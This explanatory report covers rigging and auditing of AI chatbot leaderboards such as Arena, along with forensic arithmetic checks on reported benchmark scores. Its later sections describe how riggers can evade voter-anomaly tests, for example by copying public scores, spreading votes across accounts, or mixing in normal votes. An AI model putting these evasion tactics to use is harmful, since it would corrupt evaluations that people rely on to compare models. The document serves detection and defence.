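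These numbers mostly reflect how close the leaders were. The average model in the text dataset had about 1,800 battles, which gives a 95% interval of about ±16 points. Removing two surprising losses would raise such a model's score by less than one point. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so their order depended on a few votes. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. MT-Bench was much more stable. It compares only six models, and experts judge their answers to 80 carefully chosen questions.

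These searches are also designed to find the votes that most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the text votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials.

A changed rank is not evidence of fraud. The NBA figures, for example, don't show that anyone fixed 17 games. The most influential votes aren't especially likely to be false either. A model with a 90% chance of winning should lose one battle in ten, and the formula gives those honest upsets the most influence. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend that operators collect more data or delay an update when a ranking is fragile, rather than treat the fragility as a sign of invalid votes.

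Deleting a few hundred honest votes could change which model leads the ranking, so a new leader after an operator deletes that many suspicious votes doesn't prove that those votes were rigged. A better test would be to compare the result with many random deletions of the same number of votes, matched for the models involved.

Adding or removing a whole model affects rankings even more than changing single votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by up to four places relative to the rest. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles from the text dataset, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. An operator who retires a model for ordinary reasons can therefore cause rank changes that look like the result of an attack.

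### Why confidence intervals make a ranking harder to change

A rigger can change a model's raw rank just by closing the gap to the next model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter criterion, under which the lower model had to rise until its whole confidence interval lay above its rival's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the text dataset, this raised the number of votes that had to be removed from 2 to 19, or flipped from 1 to 12. Across the datasets, the stricter criterion took about 13 times as many changes on average. That average can't include the searches that failed even after changing 5% of the data.

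The increase is large because the intervals are much wider than the gaps between models. Suppose two models each have 10,000 battles, are 3 points apart, and have intervals that extend about 7 points either way. The lower model needs about 90 rigged wins to pass the other, by the earlier formula. To pass it with separate intervals, the lower model must gain about 17 points, which takes about 500 rigged wins. If the models were only 1 point apart, the stricter criterion would take about 15 times as many wins as simply passing.

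Huang and colleagues found a similar increase for first place. When they ranked models by their confidence intervals, it took 29 removals instead of two to change which models shared the top rank.

If an operator emphasised confidence intervals, riggers would need more extra wins, which would make the rigging easier to detect. In this example, 90 extra wins are less than one standard error, while 500 are about five standard errors. But 90 are enough for a rigger who only wants a better raw rank.

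### Careless voters

Some users may vote without reading the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated this by replacing some of the 57,477 text votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose five places, from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell five, from 36th to 41st, and a third model did not move. When the same share of votes deliberately favoured Mistral-7b, it rose seven places, from 36th to 29th, so careless voting can move a model almost as far as a deliberate attack.

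Unlike rigged votes, careless votes don't consistently favour one model. If 10% of votes are random, a model with a true lead of 200 points wins about 73% of its battles instead of 76%, so its measured lead shrinks to about 176 points. All gaps shrink in the same way, so the expected order stays the same and only chance changes the ranks. An investigator could use this to tell the two apart, because carelessness should compress the whole scale, whereas rigging should shift particular models relative to the rest.

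Individual careless votes are much harder to identify, because honest people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, with unlimited time. Their agreement scores ranged from −12 to 27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. The study was very small, but it suggests that disagreeing with other voters is weak evidence of carelessness or bad faith. A user's whole voting record is better evidence, since people who disagree about single answers may still agree about which models are best overall. Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues say they could not estimate the share.

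### From old votes to the live site

All these vote counts come from old and relatively small datasets. The models in them date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and even the largest set has about 2% as many votes as Arena had collected across the whole site by June 2026. More votes make each rigged vote count for less, but smaller gaps between models make rankings easier to manipulate, so it isn't clear how the number of rigged votes needed to move a model one place has changed.

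The simulations also assume that every rigged vote counts. On the live site, Arena could block some attackers and discard other votes later. Fleisig and colleagues' main results assume that the attacker can identify the models, and their estimates for strategic voting would fall if identification became harder. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to change a live ranking.

Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a live test on 13 October 2024, using a program to send 100 prompts to Arena and submit votes. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the results. The program got past the site's bot detection, which casts doubt on Arena's later assurance about Python scripts, but the researchers could not see whether Arena counted their votes. By January 2025 Arena was also adding user logins, so the same program might fail today.

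## Checking whether reported scores are arithmetically possible

An invented or miscopied score can be easier to catch than rigged votes, because it may be impossible to get that score from the stated number of votes or questions. A score that counts rigged votes is still arithmetically correct. Researchers who look for errors and fraud in published studies have developed several tests that need only the printed numbers. Some, called impossibility tests, check whether a reported number could arise at all from the stated sample size and method. Others can show only that a result is unlikely.

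### Means of whole numbers

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the simplest impossibility test, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). If N people each give a whole-number answer, the answers add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/N. Suppose a study reports that 25 people gave a product an average rating of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings would have to add up to 25 × 3.47 = 86.75, which is impossible. The nearest possible totals, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48.

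GRIM works only on small samples. With 25 people, about a quarter of all two-decimal figures are possible means, so the test would miss about one random error in four. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible, so it would miss all of them. A questionnaire that averages four items per person reaches that limit at 25 people.

In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent psychology articles. They could apply the test to 71, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 more than one. A failed test means something in the article is wrong, but the mistake may be in the sample size instead of the mean. A typing error or a participant who skipped a question could cause a failure. Investigators therefore call such a result an inconsistency, a term that doesn't imply a particular cause.

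Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations. The squares of whole numbers are also whole numbers, so their total, Q, must be one too. If the N answers add up to S, the standard deviation follows from

SD² = (Q − S²/N) / (N − 1).

Suppose the study had reported a possible mean, 3.48, with a standard deviation of 1.20. Then S is 87, and Q would have to lie between 337.03 and 337.61, which is impossible because Q must be a whole number. A standard deviation of 1.21 would need a Q of 338, which is also impossible because Q is always odd when S is odd. The nearest possible standard deviations are 1.19 and 1.23.

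A program called SPRITE works backward from the reported statistics to sets of answers that could have produced them. It starts with a set that has the reported mean, then adjusts the values, without changing the mean, until the standard deviation also matches. This can show that the reported figures are possible only if, for example, almost everybody gave the highest or the lowest answer. SPRITE searches at random, so it can miss a matching set even if one exists. Slower programs can check every possible set. Heathers (2025) describes many such techniques in an online book, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*.

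### Recalculating p-values

The program statcheck looks for statistical results in the standard format of psychology journals, which gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that usually depends on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so statcheck recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, a t-statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, but statcheck accepts a printed "p < .05" because 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives 0.0498.

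Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on eight journals and found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 articles. About half of the articles (49.6%) had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had one on the wrong side of the usual 5% threshold for significance. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were on the wrong side of the threshold. Errors that crossed the threshold were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Researchers might be rounding deliberately, or they might check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for.

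The main criticism of statcheck is that it can flag legitimately corrected p-values as errors. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, reports that the program flagged 18 results in one of his own articles. Four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms, mostly caused by a legitimate correction. Statcheck would not have flagged an article for wrongly omitting that correction.

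Nuijten and colleagues had argued that corrections were too rare to matter, since only 0.3% of the articles they downloaded contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of his own collection of papers. He later reanalysed validation data from statcheck's developers and calculated that 60.4% of statcheck's flags were correct and that it detected 51.8% of the real errors. Statcheck did better in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), where 29 of its 34 flags were correct and it missed no errors in the results it checked. Three of the five false flags again involved corrections.

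### Groups that are too similar or too different

John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, developed a test for randomised medical trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Reports of these trials usually begin with a table of each group's average age, weight and other measurements before treatment. Any differences between the groups at that stage should be due to luck, so their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Carlisle's method combines these p-values into one for the whole trial. A value very close to either end means that the groups are more similar, or more different, than chance would normally make them.

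In 2012 Carlisle used this approach on trials by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Partly because of the analysis, journal editors asked Fujii's universities to investigate. One university dismissed him, and journals retracted 183 of his papers, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*.

Carlisle then checked 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). By chance, 10% of trials should have p-values within 0.05 of 0 or 1. But 15.2% of unretracted trials did, as did 43% of the 72 retracted ones. At a much stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the test flagged 82 unretracted trials but only eight retracted ones. The low count among retracted trials understates the test's power to detect fabrication, because journals had retracted some of them for other reasons, such as inadequate ethical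 approval.

By 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of these 90 trials and corrected six. One corrected study was a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose researchers had made an honest mistake in assigning participants. They removed the faulty data and reached similar conclusions. The editor of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called Carlisle's article "ethically questionable" and objected that the method could flag innocent researchers.

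One reason is that the method treats the measurements as independent, although tall people, for example, tend to weigh more. It converts each p-value to a z-score, adds up the k scores and divides by √k. For independent scores the result has a variance of 1, but if every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With seven scores and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.2, and an honest trial has about a 27% chance of landing in the outer 10%. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* (Betensky and Chiou, 2017) also reports substantially more false positives in simulations of properly randomised trials with moderately correlated measurements.

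In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, Klang and Olsson (2026) applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found that 26.2% had combined p-values in the outer 10% of the expected distribution. Some trials may have confused the standard deviation with the standard error, and allowing for this lowered the share to 20.6%. Separately assuming a correlation of 0.6 between all measurements lowered it from 26.2% to 12.5%. Such a high correlation seems unlikely in most trials, so these two innocent explanations probably account for only some of the excess.

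Adapting Carlisle's method to a leaderboard would raise the same problem, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together and their errors are correlated. The method also assumes continuous measurements such as weight, whereas votes have only a few possible outcomes. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) reports that a version of the method for yes-or-no data produced p-values wrong by orders of magnitude.

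The tests therefore support different conclusions:

| Test | What a failure establishes | Common innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM and GRIMMER | The printed figures and the stated sample size cannot all be right | Typing errors, missing answers |
| statcheck | The printed figures conflict, unless the researchers corrected the p-value | Corrections for multiple tests |
| Carlisle's method | The table would be unlikely in a properly randomised trial with independent measurements | Related measurements, mislabelled standard deviations |

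None of these results proves fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can determine whether a problem came from dishonesty or honest error.

### A score on a test of 198 questions

GRIM also applies directly to AI benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, where a score is the mean of many ones and zeros. GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. Answering 172 correctly gives a score of 86.9%, and answering 173 correctly gives 87.4%, so a single run cannot score 87.1%.

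That doesn't make a reported 87.1% false, because developers often average several runs or calculate scores in other ways:

| How the score was calculated | Results near 87.1% | Is 87.1% possible? |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 172/198 = 86.9%; 173/198 = 87.4% | No |
| Mean of five runs | 862/990 = 87.1% | Yes |
| One run with half marks for partly correct answers | 172.5/198 = 87.1% | Yes |
| One run in which four questions failed to load | 169/194 = 87.1% | Yes |

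The check is therefore conclusive only if the developer has stated the scoring method exactly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes a benchmark of factual knowledge, specifies that scores come from a single pass over all the questions. The benchmark also has a "partially correct" grade, so an outsider would need to know how much credit such an answer earns.

The test's power depends on what fraction of the figures that could be reported are possible scores. With n questions and r runs, there are nr + 1 possible scores. One run on 198 questions can produce only 199 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so GRIM would catch about 80% of figures invented at random. If the developer rounded to whole percentages, it would catch none. With five runs, every one-decimal score is possible except 5.0%, 15.0% and so on up to 95.0%.

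This check can't expose false scores on large benchmarks. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so every two-decimal percentage is possible. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, enough to make every one-decimal percentage possible, including the 99.2% that Reflection 70B's developer reported.

The ArenaHard experiment by Singh and colleagues used 500 prompts and reported win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. All three are possible if a tie counts as half a win. A check that assumed one comparison per prompt and no ties would raise a false alarm about all three, because every win rate would then have to be a multiple of 0.2%.

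### Errors in machine-learning papers

Researchers have used similar checks on machine-learning papers for years. Much of this work concerns programs that sort items into two groups, such as diseased and healthy patients. Such a program's results come down to four whole numbers, the correct and incorrect decisions in each group. Papers usually report percentages calculated from them. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the program identifies, specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, and accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly. With p diseased and n healthy patients,

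accuracy = (p × sensitivity + n × specificity) / (p + n).

Accuracy must therefore lie between the other two figures. A more thorough check is to search for whole numbers that would produce all the reported percentages after rounding.

An early program of this kind, DConfusion, checked studies that predict which parts of a program contain faults. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 such papers. The related *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* (2019) could check only 1,633 of 2,456 results, about two-thirds. One paper contained 165 inconsistencies.

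*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents tests that also cover averages over several subsets of the data. The tests produce no false positives if the assumptions about the experiment are right, so a failed test means that the scores or the assumptions are wrong.

A failed check can also help identify a mistake in the method. One group of studies predicted premature births from a dataset of 38 premature and 262 other pregnancies, and several reported almost perfect results. Fazekas and Kovács tested one that split the data into five parts and reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. There were 918 ways to divide the cases among the five parts, and none could produce those scores. The scores would be possible if the test data contained 244 premature births, the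 number after the researchers added artificial cases to balance the groups. This fits an earlier investigation that rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and concluded that artificial cases had probably leaked into the tests.

Fazekas and Kovács also describe their earlier check of 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Some papers counted every pixel when calculating scores, while others left out the black border, which makes up about 30% of the image and is easy to classify. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method. The rest fitted one or the other, so rankings in this field had mixed scores calculated in two different ways. Including the border inflated some scores, though each calculation could still be correct.

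Where researchers have published their code, an investigator can run it and compare the output with the paper. An automated system in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) found 20 discrepancies in 13 papers, or 57% of the papers it examined. Four were rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of the other 16.

A single impossible score is weak evidence of dishonesty because ordinary mistakes are so common in the literature. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that a checker based on GPT-5 found an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper, up from 3.8 in 2021. Nobody appears to have published a systematic check for impossible scores on a major AI leaderboard.

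### Checks on Bradley-Terry scores

There also seem to be no published impossibility tests for preference arenas, but some can be derived from the Bradley-Terry model. One uses the rule that, at the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins equal its recorded wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The rule holds because raising a model's score makes its recorded wins more probable and its recorded losses less probable. At the best fit, these two effects cancel out for a small change in score, which happens exactly when the predicted and recorded wins are equal.

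Suppose models A, B and C have scores of 1500, 1450 and 1400, and each pair has met 100 times. The formula predicts about 57 wins for A against B and 64 against C. Because the scores are rounded to whole points, A's predicted total could be anywhere from 120.9 to 121.4, so A must have won exactly 121 battles. If the arena reported 130, either the wins or the scores would be wrong. The check is less exact with more votes. If A had fought 10,000 battles, split evenly between B and C, rounding alone could shift the predicted total by up to about 14 wins either way.

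An outsider who doesn't know how often each pair of models met can still use their scores to set limits on a model's overall win rate. If model A has a score of 1500 and its opponents' scores run from 1300 to 1510, its win rate must lie between 49% and 76%.

Confidence intervals allow a rougher check. After 3,000 battles without ties, a 95% interval can hardly be narrower than ±12 points. Ties can make it narrower, but an interval of ±4 points would require about 90% of the votes to be ties.

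Another check compares two successive snapshots of the leaderboard. Suppose a model had n₁ votes in the first and n₂ in the second, and p₁ and p₂ are the win rates that correspond to its two scores. If its opponents' scores are stable, its win rate in the new votes must have been

q = (n₂p₂ − n₁p₁) / (n₂ − n₁).

This has to lie between 0 and 1. For example, a model with 3,000 votes and a score of 1450 might gain 200 votes against opponents who also average 1450:

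| New score | Implied wins in 200 new votes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1452 | 109 | Ordinary luck could explain it |
| 1460 | 146 | Possible, but far beyond ordinary luck |
| 1480 | 238 | Impossible |

Even if the model won all 200 battles, its score could rise by only about 22 points. A larger rise would prove that something other than those 200 votes changed. A rise of 10 points is possible but improbable. Like an extreme result from Carlisle's method, it could have an innocent cause, such as an improvement to the model between the snapshots.

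### Why outsiders can rarely apply these checks to Arena

Honest scores can fail these simple checks because Arena's actual calculation is more complicated. Arena gives more weight to votes on pairs it draws less often, so predicted and actual wins balance after weighting, but the raw totals can differ. Suppose A has won 60% of 900 battles against B and 60% of 100 against C, and B and C still have scores of 1450 and 1400. If each pair gets equal total weight, A's score is about 1496. The formula predicts 572 wins at that score, so an outsider who ignored the weights would find 28 of A's 600 wins unexplained.

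With style control, each battle's predicted result also depends on the length and formatting of the two answers, so an outsider would need those details for every battle. The ranking without style control doesn't require them. But since May 2026 Arena has also adjusted for the two biases it found in battles that begin in ordinary chats.

Deleting votes can make a legitimate snapshot look impossible. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 battles, but 300 of its losses came from riggers voting against it. Arena deletes those 300 votes and collects 500 new ones, of which the model wins 278. The model's total has risen by only 200 votes but by 278 wins. An outsider comparing the two snapshots would calculate a win rate of 139% in the new votes, even though Arena has made the ranking more accurate. Outsiders could infer from an impossible jump that the old votes had changed, but they would have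 to ask Arena what it had changed.

Recalculating the ranking from the complete vote file, the weights and the code would be a stronger test than any of these shortcuts. But Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, and none from battles with private variants.

### Gaming that leaves the arithmetic intact

Selective disclosure usually passes an impossibility test because the published result is real. If a developer tests 27 variants on Arena and publishes the highest score, that score still comes from actual votes. A developer who runs a model five times on the 198 questions and reports only the best run also reports an arithmetically possible score.

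Arithmetic can help detect a developer who presents their best run as an average of five. Only about 20% of true five-run averages would round to a score that a single run could also produce. If a developer reported true averages for four models, the probability that all four would be possible single-run scores is about 0.16%. Four such scores could still be honest if each model gave the same answers every time, because the average would then equal the score of every run.

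Rigged votes pass the Bradley-Terry check. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents, and a rigger adds 300 wins. The model now has 5,300 wins in 10,300 battles, and its score rises by about 10 points. The formula predicts exactly 5,300 wins at the new score.

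## Testing whether an individual voter behaves abnormally

Rigged votes may give an account an unusual voting record, even though they don't disrupt the ranking calculation. An operator that keeps account histories can compare each user's votes with other people's and calculate how often an honest user would vote the same way.

### Long runs of votes for one model

Suppose honest users choose a certain model in 55% of its battles. The chance that one of them chooses it n times in a row is 0.55^n. For 24 battles this is about 0.6 in a million, so a user with that streak is very unlikely to be a typical voter. For 10 battles it is 0.25%, so if a million honest users each saw the model ten times, about 2,500 would choose it every time.

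The better the model, the longer a suspicious run has to be:

| How often honest users choose the model | Chance of 10 straight votes | Straight votes needed to get below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% | 20 |
| 55% | 0.25% | 24 |
| 64% (100 points above its opponents) | 1.2% | 31 |
| 76% (200 points above) | 6.4% | 51 |

Few people vote often enough for this check. In a pool of 100 models, a voter needs about 1,200 battles to see a given model 24 times, but the average user had cast only 2.7 votes by January 2024, according to LMSYS. An operator can get more evidence from each account by also testing its votes in battles without the suspected model.

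### The test in the 2024 Arena paper

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS proposed a test of this kind in their 2024 paper on Arena's methods. It treats each internet address as one user and compares every new vote with past votes on the same two models. A vote for the model listed second counts as 1 and a vote for the model listed first as 0. The p-value of the new vote is

p = (1 + past votes on the pair with an equal or higher value) / (1 + all past votes on the pair).

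For example, if the second model won 9 of 99 past battles, a new vote for it has a p-value of 10/100, or 0.10. A vote for the first model has a p-value of 1, because its value is 0 and every past vote has a value of at least 0. If the new user votes like earlier users, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t.

The test then combines the user's first j votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

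M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ).

Surprising votes have small p-values and make M large. If the p-values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, M would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The operator chooses an overall false-positive rate, α, and flags the user if M exceeds a threshold that it would exceed by chance with probability α/5.

The program divides α by five because it checks each user at five random points between the 1st and the 100th vote, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. The points are random so that a rigger can't plan to vote normally just before a check. With α at 0.1, each check has a 2% threshold. Four straight votes for a model that wins only 10% of the time give an M of 18.4, just above the cut-off of 18.2.

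LMSYS tried the test on 50 users, picking 25 by hand because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. The other 25 came from a random sample of users with at least 50 votes and normal-looking prompts.

| α | Anomalous users caught | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The paper describes these results as a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%, but these figures seem to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous and the share of unflagged users who were normal. At the stricter setting, those shares were 93% (13 of 14) and 67% (24 of 36). Both depend on half of the sample being anomalous. If only 1% of users were anomalous, the same error rates would mean that about 12% of flagged users were anomalous.

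The sample is also too small to estimate the error rates precisely. One false alarm among 25 normal users is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. LMSYS chose the anomalous users for their odd prompts, so the trial doesn't show how well the test would catch someone who rigs votes using sensible prompts.

### Why the formula misses loyal voters

The printed formula has a serious flaw, because it can miss very unlikely voting patterns. The cut-off for M rises by slightly more than 2 with each vote, but a vote adds more than 2 to M only if its p-value is below about 0.37. Someone who votes 24 times for a model that usually wins 55% of its battles reaches an M of at most 29, against a cut-off of about 70. The test would never flag this user, although the chance of such a run is less than one in a million. Votes for whichever model is listed first add nothing to M.

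The problem arises because Fisher's method works best with p-values that can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a vote has only a few possible outcomes. The method still keeps false positives rare, but it loses much of its power to detect abnormal voters. The program LMSYS tested may have coded votes differently, since it flagged 8 of 25 normal users at the looser setting, far more than this formula should flag among typical voters.

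LMSYS calls the procedure a heuristic and a first step. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where people compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same formula.

### The likelihood test

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test that avoids the chi-squared approximation. The operator first estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to cast each vote. For a user with n votes, the test statistic is

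T = −2 × ln(P(vote 1) × P(vote 2) × … × P(vote n)).

T is larger when the votes are less likely. The operator then simulates many honest users with the same probabilities and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated users whose T is at least as large as the real user's. In the study, a user is flagged if the p-value is below 0.01.

Suppose a user votes in 20 battles and the stronger model has a 75% chance of winning each one. An honest user would pick the weaker model about five times. Only 0.4% of honest users would pick it 11 times or more, so the test flags anyone who does. This catches 41% of users who vote at random. With 50 battles, the cut-off becomes 21 votes for the weaker model, and the test catches 90% of random voters.

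This test works well against random voting, but it can again miss users who always vote for a strong model. If honest users choose the target model 55% of the time, a vote for it is more probable than a vote against it, so a user who always chooses it has the lowest possible T and looks more normal than almost any honest user. An operator would need a separate check for votes that are too consistent.

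### Copying the public ranking

An attacker can vote normally in battles that don't include the target model. The study simulated an attacker who always voted for the target and voted at random in other battles, and the test could identify this attacker from the random votes. But when the attacker used the public ranking to vote in those other battles, they easily avoided detection.

To copy honest voters, the attacker only needs to recognise the models, look up their public scores and use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how often to vote for each. If one model has a 100-point lead, the attacker votes for it 64% of the time. Since few battles include the target model, nearly all of the attacker's votes can look ordinary.

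Voting like a normal user when the target model is absent disguises the attacker and does little to weaken the attack. In simulations of 20,000 battles, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* compared several ways to behave in battles without the target. The target rose five places on average whether the attacker voted normally or abstained in those battles, but only three when the attacker voted at random.

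### Publishing slightly altered scores

To catch attackers who copy the ranking, the operator could publish slightly incorrect scores and keep the correct ones secret. An attacker who relies on the published scores would repeat their errors. Honest users wouldn't, because they judge the answers without knowing which models wrote them.

The operator now knows both how honest users vote and how a copying attacker would vote, so it can compare the two explanations with a likelihood ratio:

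Λ = P(the user's votes, if copying the altered scores) / P(the user's votes, if honest).

No other test with the same false-positive rate distinguishes better between these two explanations, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the published scores put A 100 points ahead. Honest users choose A half the time, and a copying attacker chooses it 64% of the time. Each vote for A then multiplies the ratio by 0.64/0.50, or 1.28, and each vote for B multiplies it by 0.36/0.50, or 0.72.

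If the operator flags a user when the ratio reaches 100, the number of votes it needs depends heavily on the size of the error in the published scores:

| Error in the published gap | How often the attacker chooses A | Votes needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | About 116 |
| 50 points | 57% | About 450 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | About 11,000 |

These are votes on pairs with an error of that size. With small errors, the test would therefore catch only very active accounts, while large errors would ruin the ranking. Even if errors in individual scores had a standard deviation of only 10 points, two models truly 3 points apart would appear in the wrong order about 42% of the time. In the study's simulations, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their correct ranks.

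The attacker could also remove some of the noise. The study suggests giving each user a different altered ranking, but someone with 25 accounts could average the 25 versions and cut the typical error to a fifth. The attacker could instead estimate the correct scores from the votes that Arena releases.

### Testing for one suspected model

A likelihood ratio can also test directly for loyalty to one target model. Suppose honest users choose the target 55% of the time and the operator guesses that a rigger would choose it 90% of the time. Each vote for the target multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.55, or about 1.64, and each vote against it by 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. Ten straight votes for the target bring the ratio to 138, above the cut-off of 100.

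The operator can update this ratio after every vote. If honest users choose the target 55% of the time, the ratio will reach 100 for at most 1% of them, however often the operator checks. Statisticians call this running measure of evidence an e-value. Unlike Fisher's method, it can allow for dependence between votes. LMSYS found that some tests based on e-values had little power, but the paper gives no details of those tests.

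An operator that doesn't know which model a rigger supports would have to run the test for every model. With 300 models, it would have to raise the cut-off from 100 to 30,000 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%. The rigger could then vote for the target model 20 times in a row without triggering an alarm.

### Defences against simulated riggers

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested three defences against simulated attacks. The first suspended users who made the same passive choice many times in a row, such as abstaining or declaring a tie, and discarded their next 200 votes. The second was the likelihood test, and the third discarded votes against strong favourites.

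| Defence | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension after 100 identical choices | Abstained unless the target appeared | The target's gain fell by about 80% |
| Likelihood test | Voted at random unless the target appeared | The test detected the attacker |
| Likelihood test | Rigged every vote with the help of past voting records | The test detected the attacker |
| Likelihood test | Did the same but voted normally about 20% of the time | Detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the gain fell by less than 15% |
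| Likelihood test | Rigged every vote using only the public scores | The attacker was hard to detect |
| Removal of votes against models with more than a 70% chance | Rigged every vote with the help of past voting records | The target rose six places instead of ten |

The suspension rule works because a rigger who waits for one model to appear abstains often. With 129 models, the target has about a 21% chance of being absent from the next 100 battles. But the rigger can avoid suspension by casting some ordinary votes, and the rule could also punish an honest user who reads answers without voting.

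The filter is applied to each vote separately, so it works even if the attacker has many accounts. But it distorts honest results. If a model had a 75% chance of beating a certain rival, the filter would discard its losses, and it would appear to win every new battle between them. With a 69% chance, all its losses would still count. A looser limit of 90% removes fewer honest votes, but the attacker still gained ten places at that setting.

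### Votes that always help the same model

A rigger can help a model by voting in battles between its rivals, so an operator might check how each vote affects the whole ranking. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for users whose votes always improve one model's position, since an honest user's votes should sometimes hurt that model.

If each honest vote has a 50% chance of helping a given model, ten in a row will all help it about 0.1% of the time. But the live site has about 300 models, so the chance that ten honest votes all help the same model could be as high as 29%. With 20 votes, the chance is at most 0.03%. Among a million honest users with 20 votes each, the check could still flag up to about 290.

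Nearly every vote provides evidence for this check, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the target to appear. The check would also expose a simple strategy that Fleisig and colleagues tested, in which the rigger votes for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model. But a rule that flags only users whose votes all help one model will miss a rigger who casts a single vote that doesn't. The operator would do better to count how often a user's votes help each model and compare the counts with what chance would produce.

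Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that strategic voting remains hard to detect when a user manipulates only some votes or a group shares the work. They recommend verified logins and limits on how many battles a user can view without voting. These measures make an attack harder even if no statistical test catches it. For example, if a rigger needs 3,000 votes for the target but can safely cast only ten from each account, the attack requires 300 accounts.

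### False alarms among a million voters

A 1% threshold flags 10,000 people when an operator applies it to a million honest voters. If honest users choose a model 55% of the time, a voter meets that threshold by choosing it eight times in a row. To flag only ten honest voters in a million, the operator would need to require 20 such votes in a row.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that all honest users have the same 55% chance of choosing the model. Suppose 1% of the million have unusual tastes and choose it 90% of the time. Each of these 10,000 users has an 8% chance of choosing it 24 times in a row. If everybody saw the model 24 times, the check would wrongly flag about 800 of them and probably no more than one or two of the other 990,000, to whom the one-in-a-million figure still applies.

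### Honest users who vote differently

A voter's choices depend on what they ask. LMSYS used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on prompts about programming games in Python but 53% on prompts about film recommendations. The samples were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose past voters chose GPT-4 over Llama in 80% of battles across all topics, but someone who asks only about films might choose GPT-4 in 53%. After 50 battles between models matched like these two, the likelihood test would wrongly flag this user about 95% of the time. An operator could avoid this by comparing the user only with past voters who asked about films, but would then have fewer past votes to use.

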